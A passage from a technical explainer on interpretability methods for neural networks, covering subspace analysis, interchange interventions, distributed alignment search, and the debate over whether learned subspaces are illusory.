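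They also lose some of the older method's flexibility. W can stretch the space as well as rotate it, so it can separate variables stored in slanted directions. *Independent Process Analysis without A Priori Dimensional Information* (2007) explains that a rotation is enough after "whitening" the data, which means rescaling them so that every direction has the same variance and no two are correlated. Huang and Hahn skip this step, so no rotation their method learns can separate two independent bits stored 60 degrees apart. They mention the assumption of perpendicular subspaces as one possible reason some of their small subspaces made no sense.

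Building large groups from small ones has a precedent in this literature too. The same 2007 paper rewrites the mutual information between subspaces as the mutual information among all the coordinates, minus the mutual information within each subspace. This suggests first making the individual coordinates as independent as possible, then grouping those that remain dependent. *Independent Subspace Analysis can Cope with the ‘Curse of Dimensionality’* (Szabó and Lőrincz, 2007) uses this approach when the subspaces' sizes are unknown.

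Splitting first and grouping afterwards doesn't always give the best answer. Szabó, Póczos and Lőrincz prove in *Separation Theorem for Independent Subspace Analysis with Sufficient Conditions* that it works for certain shapes, including two-dimensional clouds that look the same after a quarter turn. An ideal circle of twelve months has that symmetry. A circle of seven weekdays doesn't, so this condition doesn't guarantee that the method works for weekdays, although it may. Huang and Hahn reduce the risk by continuing to adjust the rotation after each merger, but they never split a merged block.

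### Are dog breeds one variable or many?

Engels and colleagues count dog breeds as a mixture of separate features because only one is active at a time. Under Huang and Hahn's principle, the same fact makes the breeds one variable, because a variable takes one value at a time.

Independent subspace analysis gives the same result as Huang and Hahn here. If "breed" consisted of two independent parts, two values of one part could each occur with two values of the other, and the four combinations would form a parallelogram. But if every breed is equally far from every other, no four breeds form a parallelogram. Breed is then irreducible under the independence condition alone, and only the mixture condition splits it.

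Huang and Hahn nevertheless remark that each of their groups can be considered an irreducible feature in Engels and colleagues' sense, since features depend on each other within a group but not between groups. This argument addresses separability but not mixtures. In the toy network, each group's activations lie on 20 rays from zero, one for each feature. Each ray lies on a line that contains a twentieth of the group's active points, and the rest are off that line. The group is therefore a mixture under the strict definition, which makes it reducible, contrary to the remark.

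It holds up better under the graded index, depending on how tightly the network packs the features. Seven equally common breeds at equal distances score 6/7, but they would score 2/7, like the weekdays, if the network arranged them around a circle. The network's width can affect this packing. In a toy network with four groups, widening the activation from 12 to 16 dimensions made directions within the groups perpendicular as well. So the breeds could go from one feature to several because the network was wider, with no change in what they mean.

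The two search procedures also treat dog breeds more similarly than their principles would suggest. Clustering by cosine similarity would put perpendicular breeds in separate clusters before the mixture index was applied. Huang and Hahn's merging rule might not join them either. Suppose there are seven equally common breeds, exactly one is active at a time, and each starts in its own one-dimensional block. Any two blocks share 0.035 bits, or 0.017 per dimension, which is below the threshold of 0.04 used in the toy experiments. The other six blocks together determine whether the seventh breed is active, but the rule compares only two blocks at a time.

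The procedures conflict on the artificial data with two circles. Engels and colleagues count the circles as two features, and their method finds both. But every point lies on one circle or the other, so knowing whether one plane is empty tells you whether the other is. The planes therefore share one bit of information, or 0.25 bits per dimension, and Huang and Hahn's rule would merge them. That seems wrong if the circles stand for unrelated things. The distribution of activations looks the same whether two things exclude each other by definition, as dog breeds do, or never share a sentence because nobody writes about them together, as might happen with two topics.

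This conflict should be rare for uncommon features in ordinary text. Two features that are each active on 1% of tokens, but never on the same one, share only about 0.00015 bits of mutual information. Exclusiveness becomes a strong statistical signal when a variable has some value on nearly every input, as the current token, position and topic do. Huang and Hahn found all three in GPT-2. In their division, "Monday" and "beagle" are two values of the current token, whereas the clustering search finds a circle of weekdays that includes "Monday" but not "beagle".

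## Testing a subspace by swapping its contents between inputs

When statistical searches disagree about a grouping, an interchange intervention provides a different kind of evidence because it tests what the network does with a subspace. The researcher has to specify in advance what the subspace should hold, using a causal model. This is a short program that uses a few named variables to solve the same task as the network, and predicts the answer after any of them changes.

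### One swap, step by step

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, explain the procedure with a tiny network that answers "true" only if both of its inputs, p and q, are true. Their causal model has one variable for p and one for q, and joins them with "and". The network has two hidden units. With 1 for true and 0 for false, their values are

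h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q and h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q,

and the network answers "true" when h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. It gets all four possible inputs right.

A swap shows that h₁ is not the network's version of p. Take a base input where only q is true and a source input where both p and q are true. In the causal model, copying p from the source into the base makes both variables true, so the output should be "true". In the network, copying h₁ from the source into the base gives h₁ = 0.60 and leaves h₂ at 0.94. They add up to 1.54, so the network outputs "false".

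The hidden units hold p and q rotated by 20 degrees, so each unit mixes the two variables. Undoing the rotation gives one coordinate equal to p and another equal to q. Swapping the p coordinate then gives the predicted answer for every pair of base and source inputs.

For an activation of any width, the swap is

x_new = (I − P)x_base + P x_source.

P is the projection onto the chosen subspace, which keeps only the part of an activation inside that subspace. I is the identity matrix. In practice, the researcher multiplies both activations by a rotation matrix R, takes the first k coordinates from the source and the rest from the base, and rotates the result back. To swap several variables at once, the researcher gives each variable its own block of coordinates, and each can have its own source.

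Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network's answer matches the causal model's. The tiny network has 16 pairs of base and source. Swapping h₁ gives the wrong answer for only one of them, so the mistaken guess scores 94%. That score needs to be compared with a baseline, because 12 of the 16 expected answers are "false" and a network that always output "false" would score 75%. In their main experiments, Geiger and colleagues balance the two answers so that chance accuracy is about 50%.

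### Learning the rotation

Earlier work tried groups of individual units. There are about 600 million ways to choose 16 units out of 32, and none of them will isolate a variable that the network stores in a rotated direction. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the rotation R instead. It swaps k rotated coordinates for a batch of inputs, measures how far the network's output is from the causal model's prediction, and adjusts R by gradient descent to reduce the difference, keeping the network's weights fixed.

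A low score can mean that gradient descent settled on a poor rotation. Geiger and colleagues ran each search from three random starts and reported the best result. A high score can also mislead, because a flexible search may find directions that produce the right answers but that the network does not normally use.

DAS also assumes that separate variables occupy perpendicular subspaces. Laird's online explanation of the method, *Distributed Alignment Search* (2024), derives this from the variables' independence, but a network can store independent variables in directions that are not perpendicular. Suppose it stores two bits in directions 60 degrees apart, and later layers recover both exactly. If the researcher swaps along the first bit's direction, the first bit's new value is off by 0.5 whenever the base and source inputs differ in the second bit. Swapping perpendicular to the second bit's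 direction transfers the first bit exactly, but changing the first bit then shifts the second by 0.5. No rotation separates the two bits cleanly. The separability index has the same weakness, since it also gives two bits stored this way a score that makes them look like one variable.

### Choosing how many dimensions to swap

Each search learns a rotation for a fixed k, so the researcher usually repeats it with several values. If k is too small, part of the variable stays at its base value, and if k is too large, the swap can bring over other information from the source. Trying every k for an activation with 1,024 dimensions would take 1,024 searches, and most researchers try only a few.

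Boundless DAS, which Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, introduced, learns the size along with the rotation. Each variable gets a block of rotated coordinates between two boundaries, b and b′, which can take fractional values. Coordinate i has the weight

mᵢ = σ((i − b)/β) × σ((b′ − i)/β),

where σ is the sigmoid and β is a temperature, as in the search for the mixture index. The swapped coordinate is (1 − mᵢ) times its base value plus mᵢ times its source value. The soft edges again let gradient descent adjust the boundaries.

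Suppose the upper boundary is at 20.5 and the lower one is far away. At β = 1, coordinate 20 takes 62% of its value from the source and coordinate 21 takes 38%. At β = 0.1, the shares are 99.3% and 0.7%. Wu and colleagues lower β during training. For the final test, they round every weight to 0 or 1, so each coordinate is either swapped completely or left unchanged.

The objective rewards correct answers and has no penalty for size, so a block can grow as long as the extra coordinates don't affect the answer. The learned size therefore works, but it may be larger than the variable requires.

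Wu and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca, an instruction-tuned version of the LLaMA language model with 7 billion parameters. The task was to say "yes" only if a price lay between two given amounts, which Alpaca did correctly 85% of the time. They compared four causal models:

- One has a single true-or-false variable for whether the price is above the lower limit.
- Another adds a variable for whether the price is below the upper limit.
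- A third uses the midpoint between the limits.
- The last treats the pair of limits as one variable.

The models that check one or both limits reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of at least 0.85, compared with about 0.50 for a random rotation. The models that use the midpoint or the pair of limits peaked at around 0.72, compared with a baseline of about 0.60.

The swap results therefore support the limit checks over the midpoint. They don't distinguish the model with one check from the model with two, but there is no need to choose between them, because the model with one check is a less detailed description of the same process. A good score shows that a description is accurate at its own level of detail, and a more detailed one may be accurate too.

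### Carrying a variable and being one unit

A high IIA for a whole subspace shows that the subspace carries a variable, meaning that swapping its contents is enough to change the variable's value. It does not show whether the subspace is a single unit or could be divided further.

A successful swap does not show whether a subspace holds one variable or several. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, describe an operation called variable merge, which replaces several variables with one whose values are their combinations. If a model with separate variables for latitude and longitude describes a network correctly, so does the merged model with a single variable for "place". Swapping the value of "place" between inputs will succeed under either model, and only trying to change latitude alone can show that the merged variable has parts.

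Engels and colleagues try to define both properties in an appendix on alternatives to their statistical definition. They start with a set of prompts and a function h that turns the network's output into a single result, such as the weekday with the highest score. M is the part of the network after the chosen activation. A projection P gives a representation space if

h(M((I − P)x + Px′)) = h(M(x′))

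for every two prompts in the set, where x and x′ are their activations. Swapping the subspace must always produce the source prompt's result.

The whole activation space always satisfies this. For the whole space, P is the identity matrix, so (I − P)x is zero and the swapped activation is simply x′. Both sides of the equation are then the same calculation. The result holds for any network and any prompts, and reveals nothing about how the network represents days. (The argument treats the activation as everything that the rest of the network receives. In a language model, later layers also use activations at other positions in the text, so the whole space is certain to pass only if the researcher swaps all the positions that matter.)

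The whole activation space can fail an IIA test because the causal model also specifies what must stay the same. The earlier circuit, for example, checks whether each of two pairs of objects matches, then compares the two answers. Swapping its whole activation to change the left pair's answer also replaces the right pair's answer. If each pair matches half the time, the source and base inputs have different right-hand answers in half of the swaps. The output is wrong in those swaps, so the IIA is 50%, the same as guessing.

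Engels and colleagues exclude the trivial case by requiring the representation space to be minimal, meaning that no space with fewer dimensions passes the test. They call a minimal space with more than one dimension a multi-dimensional representation. But a minimal space can still contain more than one variable. For example, if the prompts ask which country a place is in, and the network works this out from latitude and longitude, the smallest space that carries the answer must include both.

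Their definition of reducibility is meant to settle this. P is reducible if it splits into two perpendicular parts, P₁ and P₂, such that

h(M(P₁x) + M(P₂x)) = h(M(P₁x + P₂x)).

On the left, the rest of the network runs on each part alone and the researcher adds the two outputs. On the right, it runs on both parts together. The definition also requires P₁ and P₂ to be representation spaces themselves.

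No parts can meet that extra requirement when P is minimal, because each part has fewer dimensions than P and no space with fewer dimensions than a minimal P can be a representation space. Read literally, the definition therefore makes every minimal representation space irreducible, including the one that holds latitude and longitude. The equation also counts any constant in the output twice, once for each part, which can change which answer scores highest. Anyone who wanted to use the definition as a test would first need to fix both problems.

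### Equality and entailment

Geiger and colleagues use a more practical test of whether a subspace can be divided. After DAS finds a subspace for a variable, they freeze its rotation and run DAS again within the subspace, using a more detailed causal model. If half of the subspace carries one of the values from which the variable could be computed, the subspace can be divided.

One of the two networks tested this way was a small three-layer network for the task with two pairs of objects, where each object is a random list of numbers. It learned the task perfectly, including for objects that were not in its training data. The variable of interest was whether the left pair matches, and the possible ingredient was the identity of the first object.

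The other was BERT, a Google language model with 768-dimensional activations, fine-tuned on pairs of sentences that differ in one word. The task is to classify whether one sentence implies the other. A man in a taxi is in a car, so "taxi" entails "car". Negation reverses the direction, because a man who isn't in a taxi may still be in a car. The causal model therefore has one variable for whether there is a negation and one for whether the first word entails the second. The possible ingredient was the identity of one of the two words.

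The table gives the IIA for the first layer of the equality network with 32 units and for layer 9 of BERT. The swaps covered 2, 4 or 16 dimensions per variable in the equality network, and 64, 128 or 256 in BERT. The searches inside a subspace used half as many dimensions.

| What the swap should change | Small swap | Medium swap | Large swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
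| Whether the left pair matches | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| First object, searching the whole layer | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| First object, searching inside the left-pair subspace | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Negation and word entailment | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Word entailment | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One word, searching the whole layer | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| One word, searching inside the entailment subspace | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

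In the equality network, DAS found subspaces for the two matching relations, but the search for the first object inside the left-pair subspace did no better than chance. Geiger and colleagues conclude that the network encodes the relation and not the objects. In BERT, half of the entailment subspace was enough to replace one of the words. They conclude that this subspace is a "data structure" that holds two words, from which later layers compute the relation.

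The equality result is plausible. *Causal Abstraction* describes a hand-built network for the same task. Its first layer computes the difference between the two objects in each pair. Many pairs have the same difference, so the difference shows whether the objects match but not what they are.

However, the search inside the left-pair subspace adds little evidence. DAS had already failed to find the first object anywhere in the layer, so it was unlikely to find it in part of that layer. The search also looked for only one of the quantities the subspace might hold. If the trained network resembles the hand-built one, its subspace may encode how much the objects differ as well as whether they do. A Boolean variable needs only two values, yet the IIA for the left pair kept rising up to 16 dimensions. This could mean that the network spreads the relation over many directions, or that the subspace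 holds several quantities that together determine it.

The large swap's score for the two relations together also fell with depth, from 0.99 in the first layer to 0.67 in the second and 0.53 in the third. This may be because the network has largely merged the two answers into the final verdict by the second layer, so the left pair no longer has a separate answer that can be swapped.

In BERT, searching the whole layer for a 64-dimensional subspace that carried the word gave an IIA of 0.94. Searching for one only inside the 128-dimensional entailment subspace gave 0.97. The whole-layer search could have chosen this second subspace but didn't find it, so a modest IIA doesn't rule out a better subspace.

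The BERT result also depends on the source sentences. Geiger and colleagues chose new words that were more general or more specific than the base's premise word, to avoid unclear pairs such as "car" and "tree". On one reading of their appendix, each source then paired the new word with that same premise word. If so, the source already had the relation that the swap should produce, and copying the relation would give the right answer even if the subspace held no information about words. Since 64 dimensions were enough to carry the relation perfectly, half of a larger subspace might well carry it too. A stricter test would use sources with a different premise word, chosen so that the new word is more general than one of the two premise words and more specific than the other.

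### Half of a weekday

On the idealised weekday circle, Monday is at (1, 0) and Wednesday is at (−0.223, 0.975). With Monday as the base and Wednesday as the source, swapping only the horizontal coordinate gives (−0.223, 0). Like the earlier half-swap from Thursday, this points midway between Thursday and Friday, but it is less than a quarter of the way from the centre to the edge. Swapping only the vertical coordinate gives (1, 0.975), which is outside the circle at an angle of 44 degrees. The nearest day by angle is Tuesday, at 51 degrees, which neither input mentioned. If the network used only the angle, it would answer "two days from Monday" with "Thursday", the correct answer for Tuesday.

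Choosing other axes doesn't help. Whatever the axes, the two half-swapped points are the remaining corners of a rectangle that has Monday and Wednesday at opposite corners. All such corners lie on the circle whose diameter is the line from Monday to Wednesday. That circle meets the weekday circle only at those two days, so a half-swap can never land on a third day. It can land on Monday or Wednesday if one axis is parallel to the line between them, in which case swapping one coordinate turns Monday into Wednesday and swapping the other changes nothing. Any given pair of axes meets this condition for at most three of the 21 pairs of days.

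Swapping one coordinate between two places on a map still gives a real place. If the base is Cairo (about 30°N, 31°E) and the source is Oslo (about 60°N, 11°E), swapping only the latitude gives a point just east of Saint Petersburg, and swapping only the longitude gives a point in western Libya. The causal model can predict that the latitude swap will change the answer to "Is this north of Rome?" and that the longitude swap won't.

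A half-swap that produces a real value doesn't prove that the two parts are separate variables. Suppose the twelve months lie on a circle, with January opposite July. If the axes are at 45 degrees to the line between them, a half-swap gives exactly April or October. Both are months, but the swap doesn't change one property of the month while leaving another alone. The parts are separate variables only if the same description of what each one does holds across many base and source inputs.

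*Causal Abstraction* helps explain why splitting a subspace into two variables is a stronger claim than treating it as one. An alignment gives a meaning only to values that some input produces. If the weekday plane is one variable, the seven points for the days have a meaning, and other points, such as (−0.223, 0), have none. If its coordinates are two variables, every combination of a horizontal and a vertical value needs a meaning. The seven days on the circle have four different horizontal values and seven vertical ones, which makes 28 combinations, 21 of which are not days. The split fails unless the causal model predicts what the network does at all 28.

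The same theory requires interventions on different variables to give the same result in either order, and a second intervention on the same variable to override the first. Swaps of perpendicular coordinates always meet these conditions, on both the weekday circle and the map, so meeting them does not show that the coordinates are meaningful variables.

### Separate changes and additive effects

The half-swaps test whether a researcher can change the parts of a subspace separately and get a meaningful result, while the equation in Engels and colleagues' appendix tests whether the parts' effects on the output add up. A convenient version of the second test compares four runs, one for each way of taking the two parts from the base or the source. The effects add up if changing both parts shifts the output by the sum of the shifts from changing each part alone.

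Latitude and longitude can pass the half-swap test and fail the additive one. Suppose a network gives "Norway" a score of 1 for places in Norway and 0 for all others. If the input is Cairo, swapping in only Oslo's latitude or only its longitude leaves the score at 0, but swapping in both raises it to 1. The separate effects add up to 0 while the joint effect is 1, even though each coordinate has a clear meaning of its own.

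The weekday circle can show the reverse: the effects of swapping its two coordinates add perfectly, yet swapping either one alone doesn't produce a meaningful day. Suppose the network scores each day by multiplying the coordinates of the current point by those of the day and adding the two products. At Monday's point, the score for Wednesday is −0.22. Swapping in Wednesday's horizontal coordinate raises it by 0.27, and swapping in the vertical one raises it by 0.95. Swapping both raises it by 1.22, exactly the sum. The same holds for every other day, because the score is linear in the current point's coordinates. It also holds for questions such as "two days from Monday", because adding a fixed number of days only rotates the plane.

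The appendix's equation holds exactly for this network, so the equation alone would allow the weekday plane to be split. Only the requirement that each part be a representation space prevents this, and that requirement also prevents latitude and longitude from being split. Half-swaps distinguish the two examples, but neither condition in the definition does.

Additivity also depends on where one measures the output. In the tiny network for "and", making p true raises h₁ + h₂ by 1.28, making q true raises it by 0.60, and making both true raises it by 1.88, so the effects on the sum are additive. The effects on the answer are not, because the answer changes only when both inputs are true. Exclusive-or, where the answer is "true" if exactly one input is, is a more extreme case, because the effect of changing one input reverses when the other changes. In both cases the inputs are separate variables,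 but a researcher who tested for additivity in the final answer would merge them.

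## Checking that a measured effect comes from the network

A subspace learned by gradient descent can pass the swap test even if the network never uses it as a variable. The learned direction may connect parts of the activation that are normally unrelated, or have a larger effect than anything the network does by itself. The swap may also create an activation that no input produces, and a very flexible map between activations and variables can solve the task itself.

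### A direction that joins two unrelated parts

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate the first problem with a small network that copies a number, x. It computes three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third. Only the third value carries x to the output. They call the first direction causally disconnected because the output doesn't depend on it. They call the second direction dormant because its value is always 0 in a normal run but would affect the output if something changed it.

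Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. Swapping the third value gives (1, 0, 5) and the correct output of 5. Now suppose we swap along the direction halfway between the first two axes, (1, 1, 0)/√2. The base and source differ by 4 in the first value, and the swap adds half of that difference to each of the first two values. The result is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This swap also gives the correct output, although neither of the first two values carries the input to the output. The direction picks up the difference between the inputs from the first value, which doesn't affect the output, and changes the output through the second value, which doesn't depend on the input.

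Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, using a task called indirect object identification, in which the model has to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went shopping, and John gave some milk to" with the name that occurs only once. The variable they looked for was which of the two names comes first. Earlier work had traced it through the model's attention heads, which copy information between positions in the text. Some heads in layers 7 and 8 write it to the residual stream, the running total to which every component adds its output, and later heads read it from there. The MLP of layer 8 is between these two groups of heads, but the earlier work found no significant role for it in this task. This MLP expands the activation into 3,072 hidden units and compresses it again to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 of its 3,072 hidden dimensions can't affect anything later.

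DAS learned one direction in the MLP's hidden units and another in the residual stream. Each test swapped the activation along one of these directions between two sentences that differed only in the order of the names. The model's preference for the right name is that name's score (logit) minus the other name's, and the effect of a swap is the percentage drop in this preference. A drop of 100% removes the preference, and a larger drop reverses it.

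| What the swap replaces | Drop in preference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Connected part of that direction | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Disconnected part of that direction | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Connected part of that direction | 127.5% | 63.1% |
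| Disconnected part of that direction | 13.9% | 0.4% |

Makelov and colleagues propose removing the disconnected part of a learned direction and swapping along what remains. In the MLP, this eliminates most of the effect, even though the removed part can't influence the output. Most of the effect survives in the residual stream, where every direction is read by some later component, so they counted a part as disconnected if three important later heads don't read it. A second check is to swap the whole MLP activation, which slightly strengthens the preference for the right name.

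An alternative explanation is that the MLP contains two subspaces that both carry the order of the names but cancel each other out, and the learned direction changes only one of them. Makelov and colleagues accept that this is possible but think it unlikely, because their argument predicts such a direction in every MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream, and it would be surprising if all these MLPs took part in the task. They also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so finding one is little evidence of what the trained weights do.

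### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They point out that activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore. A direction that describes this variation faithfully will often have a disconnected part, so having one is not a fault.

They support this with the copying network. Its third hidden value is the faithful one, yet they calculate that removing the disconnected part of that direction leaves only 20% of the effect. With a base of 1 and a source of 5, the output is 1.8 instead of 5. But they get this figure by swapping along the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2) without first scaling it to length 1, which a swap of a one-dimensional subspace requires. With the scaling, the hidden values are (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5, so the faithful direction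 passes the check.

Unfortunately, swapping along the connected part of the illusory direction also gives 5. The copying network has a single output, which responds only to the direction (0, 2, 1), so every learned direction that affects the output has the same connected part, up to length, and gives the same result. The check is more informative in GPT-2's MLP, where the connected part can be any direction in a 768-dimensional space.

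Wu and colleagues also object to the evidence from GPT-2. The MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of answers, which they would count as finding nothing. The drop in preference can exaggerate such a small effect. If the model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and a swap lowers this to 0.5025, the preference has dropped by about 50%, but the answer is the same. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure the drop in preference because networks often spread a signal over several components. Three components that each remove half of the preference would together reverse it, even if none of them could flip an answer alone.

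In their replication, Wu and colleagues also found an IIA of about 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP. But when they searched the layer's attention heads one at a time, every head scored 0%, including the two that earlier work had singled out. Those two together scored less than 20%, and the combined output of all the heads scored about 48%. This suggests that a head can score 0% alone and still carry part of the information. They conclude that the name order is distributed across heads, which also means that a search for one variable can fail because it covers too small a part of the layer.

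Their criticism of a second experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts in GPT-2 XL, for example to make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. A direction trained and tested on a single pair only has to produce the source's answer, so it provides no evidence of a variable shared with other facts. But in the name task, Makelov and colleagues tested their directions on new names, objects and sentence templates.

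The two groups disagree more about what to call the measurements than about the measurements themselves. The learned MLP direction moves the output towards the wrong name, but the MLP's full activation doesn't. Even if the direction counts as a discovery about the network's hidden structure, it isn't evidence that the MLP normally passes on the order of the names.

### When a part does more than the whole

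The residual direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful lowers the preference by 140.7%, even though the whole residual stream, which contains that direction, lowers it by only 123.6%. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains how a part can have a larger effect than the whole, and argues that the extra effect comes mostly from how DAS is trained.

Let Δ be the source activation minus the base activation, and let w be the gradient of the output, which gives the output's response to a small change in each direction. They take the gradient at the midpoint between the two activations. To first order, meaning that one ignores the curvature of the output, replacing the whole activation changes the output by w · Δ. Swapping only the subspace with projection P changes it by w · PΔ. If perpendicular subspaces with projections P₁ to Pₖ together fill the space, their shares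 of Δ add up to Δ, and therefore

w · Δ = w · P₁Δ + … + w · PₖΔ.

The effects of the parts add up to the effect of the whole, regardless of how the parts were chosen. So one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts combined move the output in the opposite direction.

Their two-dimensional example has Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). The whole swap changes the output by 1, and so does a swap along the first axis, the direction in which the inputs differ. The direction with the largest effect lies halfway between Δ and w, at 22.5 degrees to the first axis. Swapping along it moves the activation by (0.854, 0.354) and the output by 1.207. The perpendicular part of the swap would move the activation by (0.146, −0.354) and the output by −0.207. The 22.5-degree direction has a larger effect than the first axis because swapping along it adds 0.354 along the second axis, where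 the base and source don't differ. It is therefore a worse description of what changed.

If w is (0, 1) instead, swapping the whole activation has no effect, because the output doesn't depend on the only coordinate that changed. Swapping only along the direction halfway between Δ and w still gives an effect of 0.5. This is the illusion that Makelov and colleagues described, where the first axis is disconnected and the second is dormant.

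Over many pairs of inputs, the possible effects of a single direction run from the smallest to the largest eigenvalue of a matrix M, the average of ½(wΔᵀ + Δwᵀ). The effect of the whole is the sum of all the eigenvalues. When every pair has the same gradient direction, the largest effect is

½(1 + 1/cos θ)

times the effect of the whole, where θ is the angle between that direction and the average change, with each pair weighted by the size of its gradient. At 45 degrees this gives 1.207. At 79.7 degrees, the median that Tanyel and Ayvaz measured on tasks with two possible answers, it gives about 3.3.

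How close a learned direction comes to this limit depends on the training objective. DAS usually minimises cross-entropy, which keeps falling as a swap makes the source's answer more probable, even after the swap has matched the network's own confidence. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared cross-entropy with a squared error that is smallest when the swap has exactly the effect of changing the whole input. They ran both on 90 tasks, including grammar, sentiment, facts about cities and the name task, in fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters.

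They first intervened at the readout, the last activation before the output, where replacing the whole activation has exactly the same effect as replacing the input. DAS with cross-entropy exceeded this effect in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task. Its median effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times that of replacing the input, depending on the model. When DAS was trained with squared error from the same starting directions, its effect differed from that of replacing the input by a median of 3.0%. Since only the objective had changed, the excess can't be evidence that cross-entropy found a better-isolated variable.

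A part could also have a larger effect than the whole if the sentence pair changes two variables with opposite effects and the part isolates one of them. Some of the grammar tasks, for example, change both the subject noun and its number (singular or plural). Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt these pairs so that only the number changed, and DAS still exceeded the whole in all 84 combinations of model and task. Changing only the noun had an average effect of zero.

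Inside the network, Tanyel and Ayvaz compared DAS with whole-state patching, which replaces the entire activation at the same site and so involves no learned choice. DAS had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of 18,221 sites in six small models. At 4,300 sites, DAS had an effect where whole-state patching showed none, but most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the input's effect. Much of DAS's excess effect over whole-state patching came from changes in the attention patterns of later heads. When they held all attention patterns at their values from the base run, 58% of the total excess disappeared, while whole-state patching kept 90% of its effect.

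### A check to report with each learned effect

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend three steps:

1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same site, either alone or as the amount the site adds when one other region of the sentence is swapped too, whichever is larger.
2. Report the learned effect as a multiple of this reference, and attribute any excess to the training objective.
3. If the reference is not clearly above zero, don't treat the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the site.

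They also recommend repeating the learned swap with attention held fixed. They illustrate the check on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, using a movie review that contains the words "sweet" and "cherished". At "sweet" in layer 8, the learned effect is 0.53 times the input's effect, which does not exceed the reference of 0.54. At "cherished" in layer 10, the learned effect is 0.86 and the reference is only 0.10. Holding attention fixed reduces the learned effect there to 0.09.

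This check can change how published scores are interpreted. On CausalGym, a benchmark with 29 grammar tasks, the median score of DAS is two to three times that of whole-state patching at every published model size. Ranking by effect size therefore favors DAS, the one method trained to make the effect large. Accuracy can hide the problem, because the DAS and whole-state swaps get equal scores if both give the right answer on every pair, even when their effects differ greatly.

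A bad direction can also have a learned effect that matches the reference. In the copying network, the illusory direction has exactly the same effect as the whole, so it passes both this check and the one that Makelov and colleagues proposed. We can tell that it is illusory because it adds 2 to a hidden value that is 0 for every input.

The reference is not a strict upper limit on what the network does. Replacing the whole activation at only some positions mixes two runs, and in one model this moved the output by 120% of the input's effect. The reference also covers at most two regions of the sentence, so it misses variables spread over three or more. And if the effects of two variables at a site cancel, whole-state patching will give an effect of zero even though the network computes both. A low reference is therefore good evidence about the site's net contribution, but weaker evidence about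 which variables it contains.

### Additivity and unity

The theorem also matters for deciding whether a subspace is one variable or several. If, by the theorem, the effects of perpendicular parts always add to first order, we can infer that additive effects can't show that the parts are separate variables. The effects add for the two coordinates of a weekday circle, which together encode one variable, just as they do for latitude and longitude, which are two.

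Any failure to add must come from the curvature of the output. Suppose a swap consists of two perpendicular parts, a and b. To second order, the effect of swapping both minus the sum of their separate effects is

aᵀHb,

where H is the matrix of the output's second derivatives. This interaction shrinks faster than the effects themselves. If both parts are half as large, their separate effects are about half as large, but the interaction is only a quarter as large.

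For example, suppose the output is the product of two coordinates that both start at 1. Raising either one to 2 adds 1 to the output, and raising both adds 3, so the interaction is 1, a third of the joint effect. If the coordinates rise only to 1.1, the separate effects are 0.1 each and the joint effect is 0.21. The interaction is then 0.01, less than 5% of the joint effect, and measurement noise could hide it.

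A test for interactions therefore needs full-sized swaps at a site before the computation that would combine the parts. The readout is a poor choice because usually only a normalisation step and a matrix multiplication follow it. In a network that looks up a country from latitude and longitude, the two coordinates interact before the lookup, but the readout may contain only the answer.

Averaging can hide interactions too. Many test sets, including CausalGym's, contain every pair twice, once with base and source swapped. Tanyel and Ayvaz show that at the readout the second-order terms of the two versions cancel, which makes their first-order estimates more accurate. The same cancellation removes the average interaction between two parts, even if they interact strongly in every pair. A researcher testing whether a subspace is one variable should therefore measure the interaction in each pair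 separately.

### Swapped states that never occur naturally

Full-sized swaps can take the activation far from anything the network normally computes. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove that this is hard to avoid. Suppose the natural activations for some class of inputs fill a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin. If the base is at (0, 1) and the source at (1, 0), swapping the first coordinate gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. With enough swaps, the same thing happens for every shape except a box with its sides parallel to the axes, because in such a box each coordinate can take any of its values whatever the others are.

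The causal test is related to the statistical one. If two parts of a subspace are independent, every combination of their values can occur, so swapping one part never produces an unnatural combination within that subspace. Swapping one part therefore often creates unnatural states in planes that are hard to split according to the separability index, such as the weekday circle.

Grant and colleagues also compared natural activations with those produced by Boundless DAS, by swaps along the difference between two averages, and by reconstruction with a sparse autoencoder. In all three cases, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than two natural samples were from each other. They stress that this doesn't make the methods' conclusions wrong.

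Some departures are harmless. If v is a change that the next weight matrix W ignores, then

W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh,

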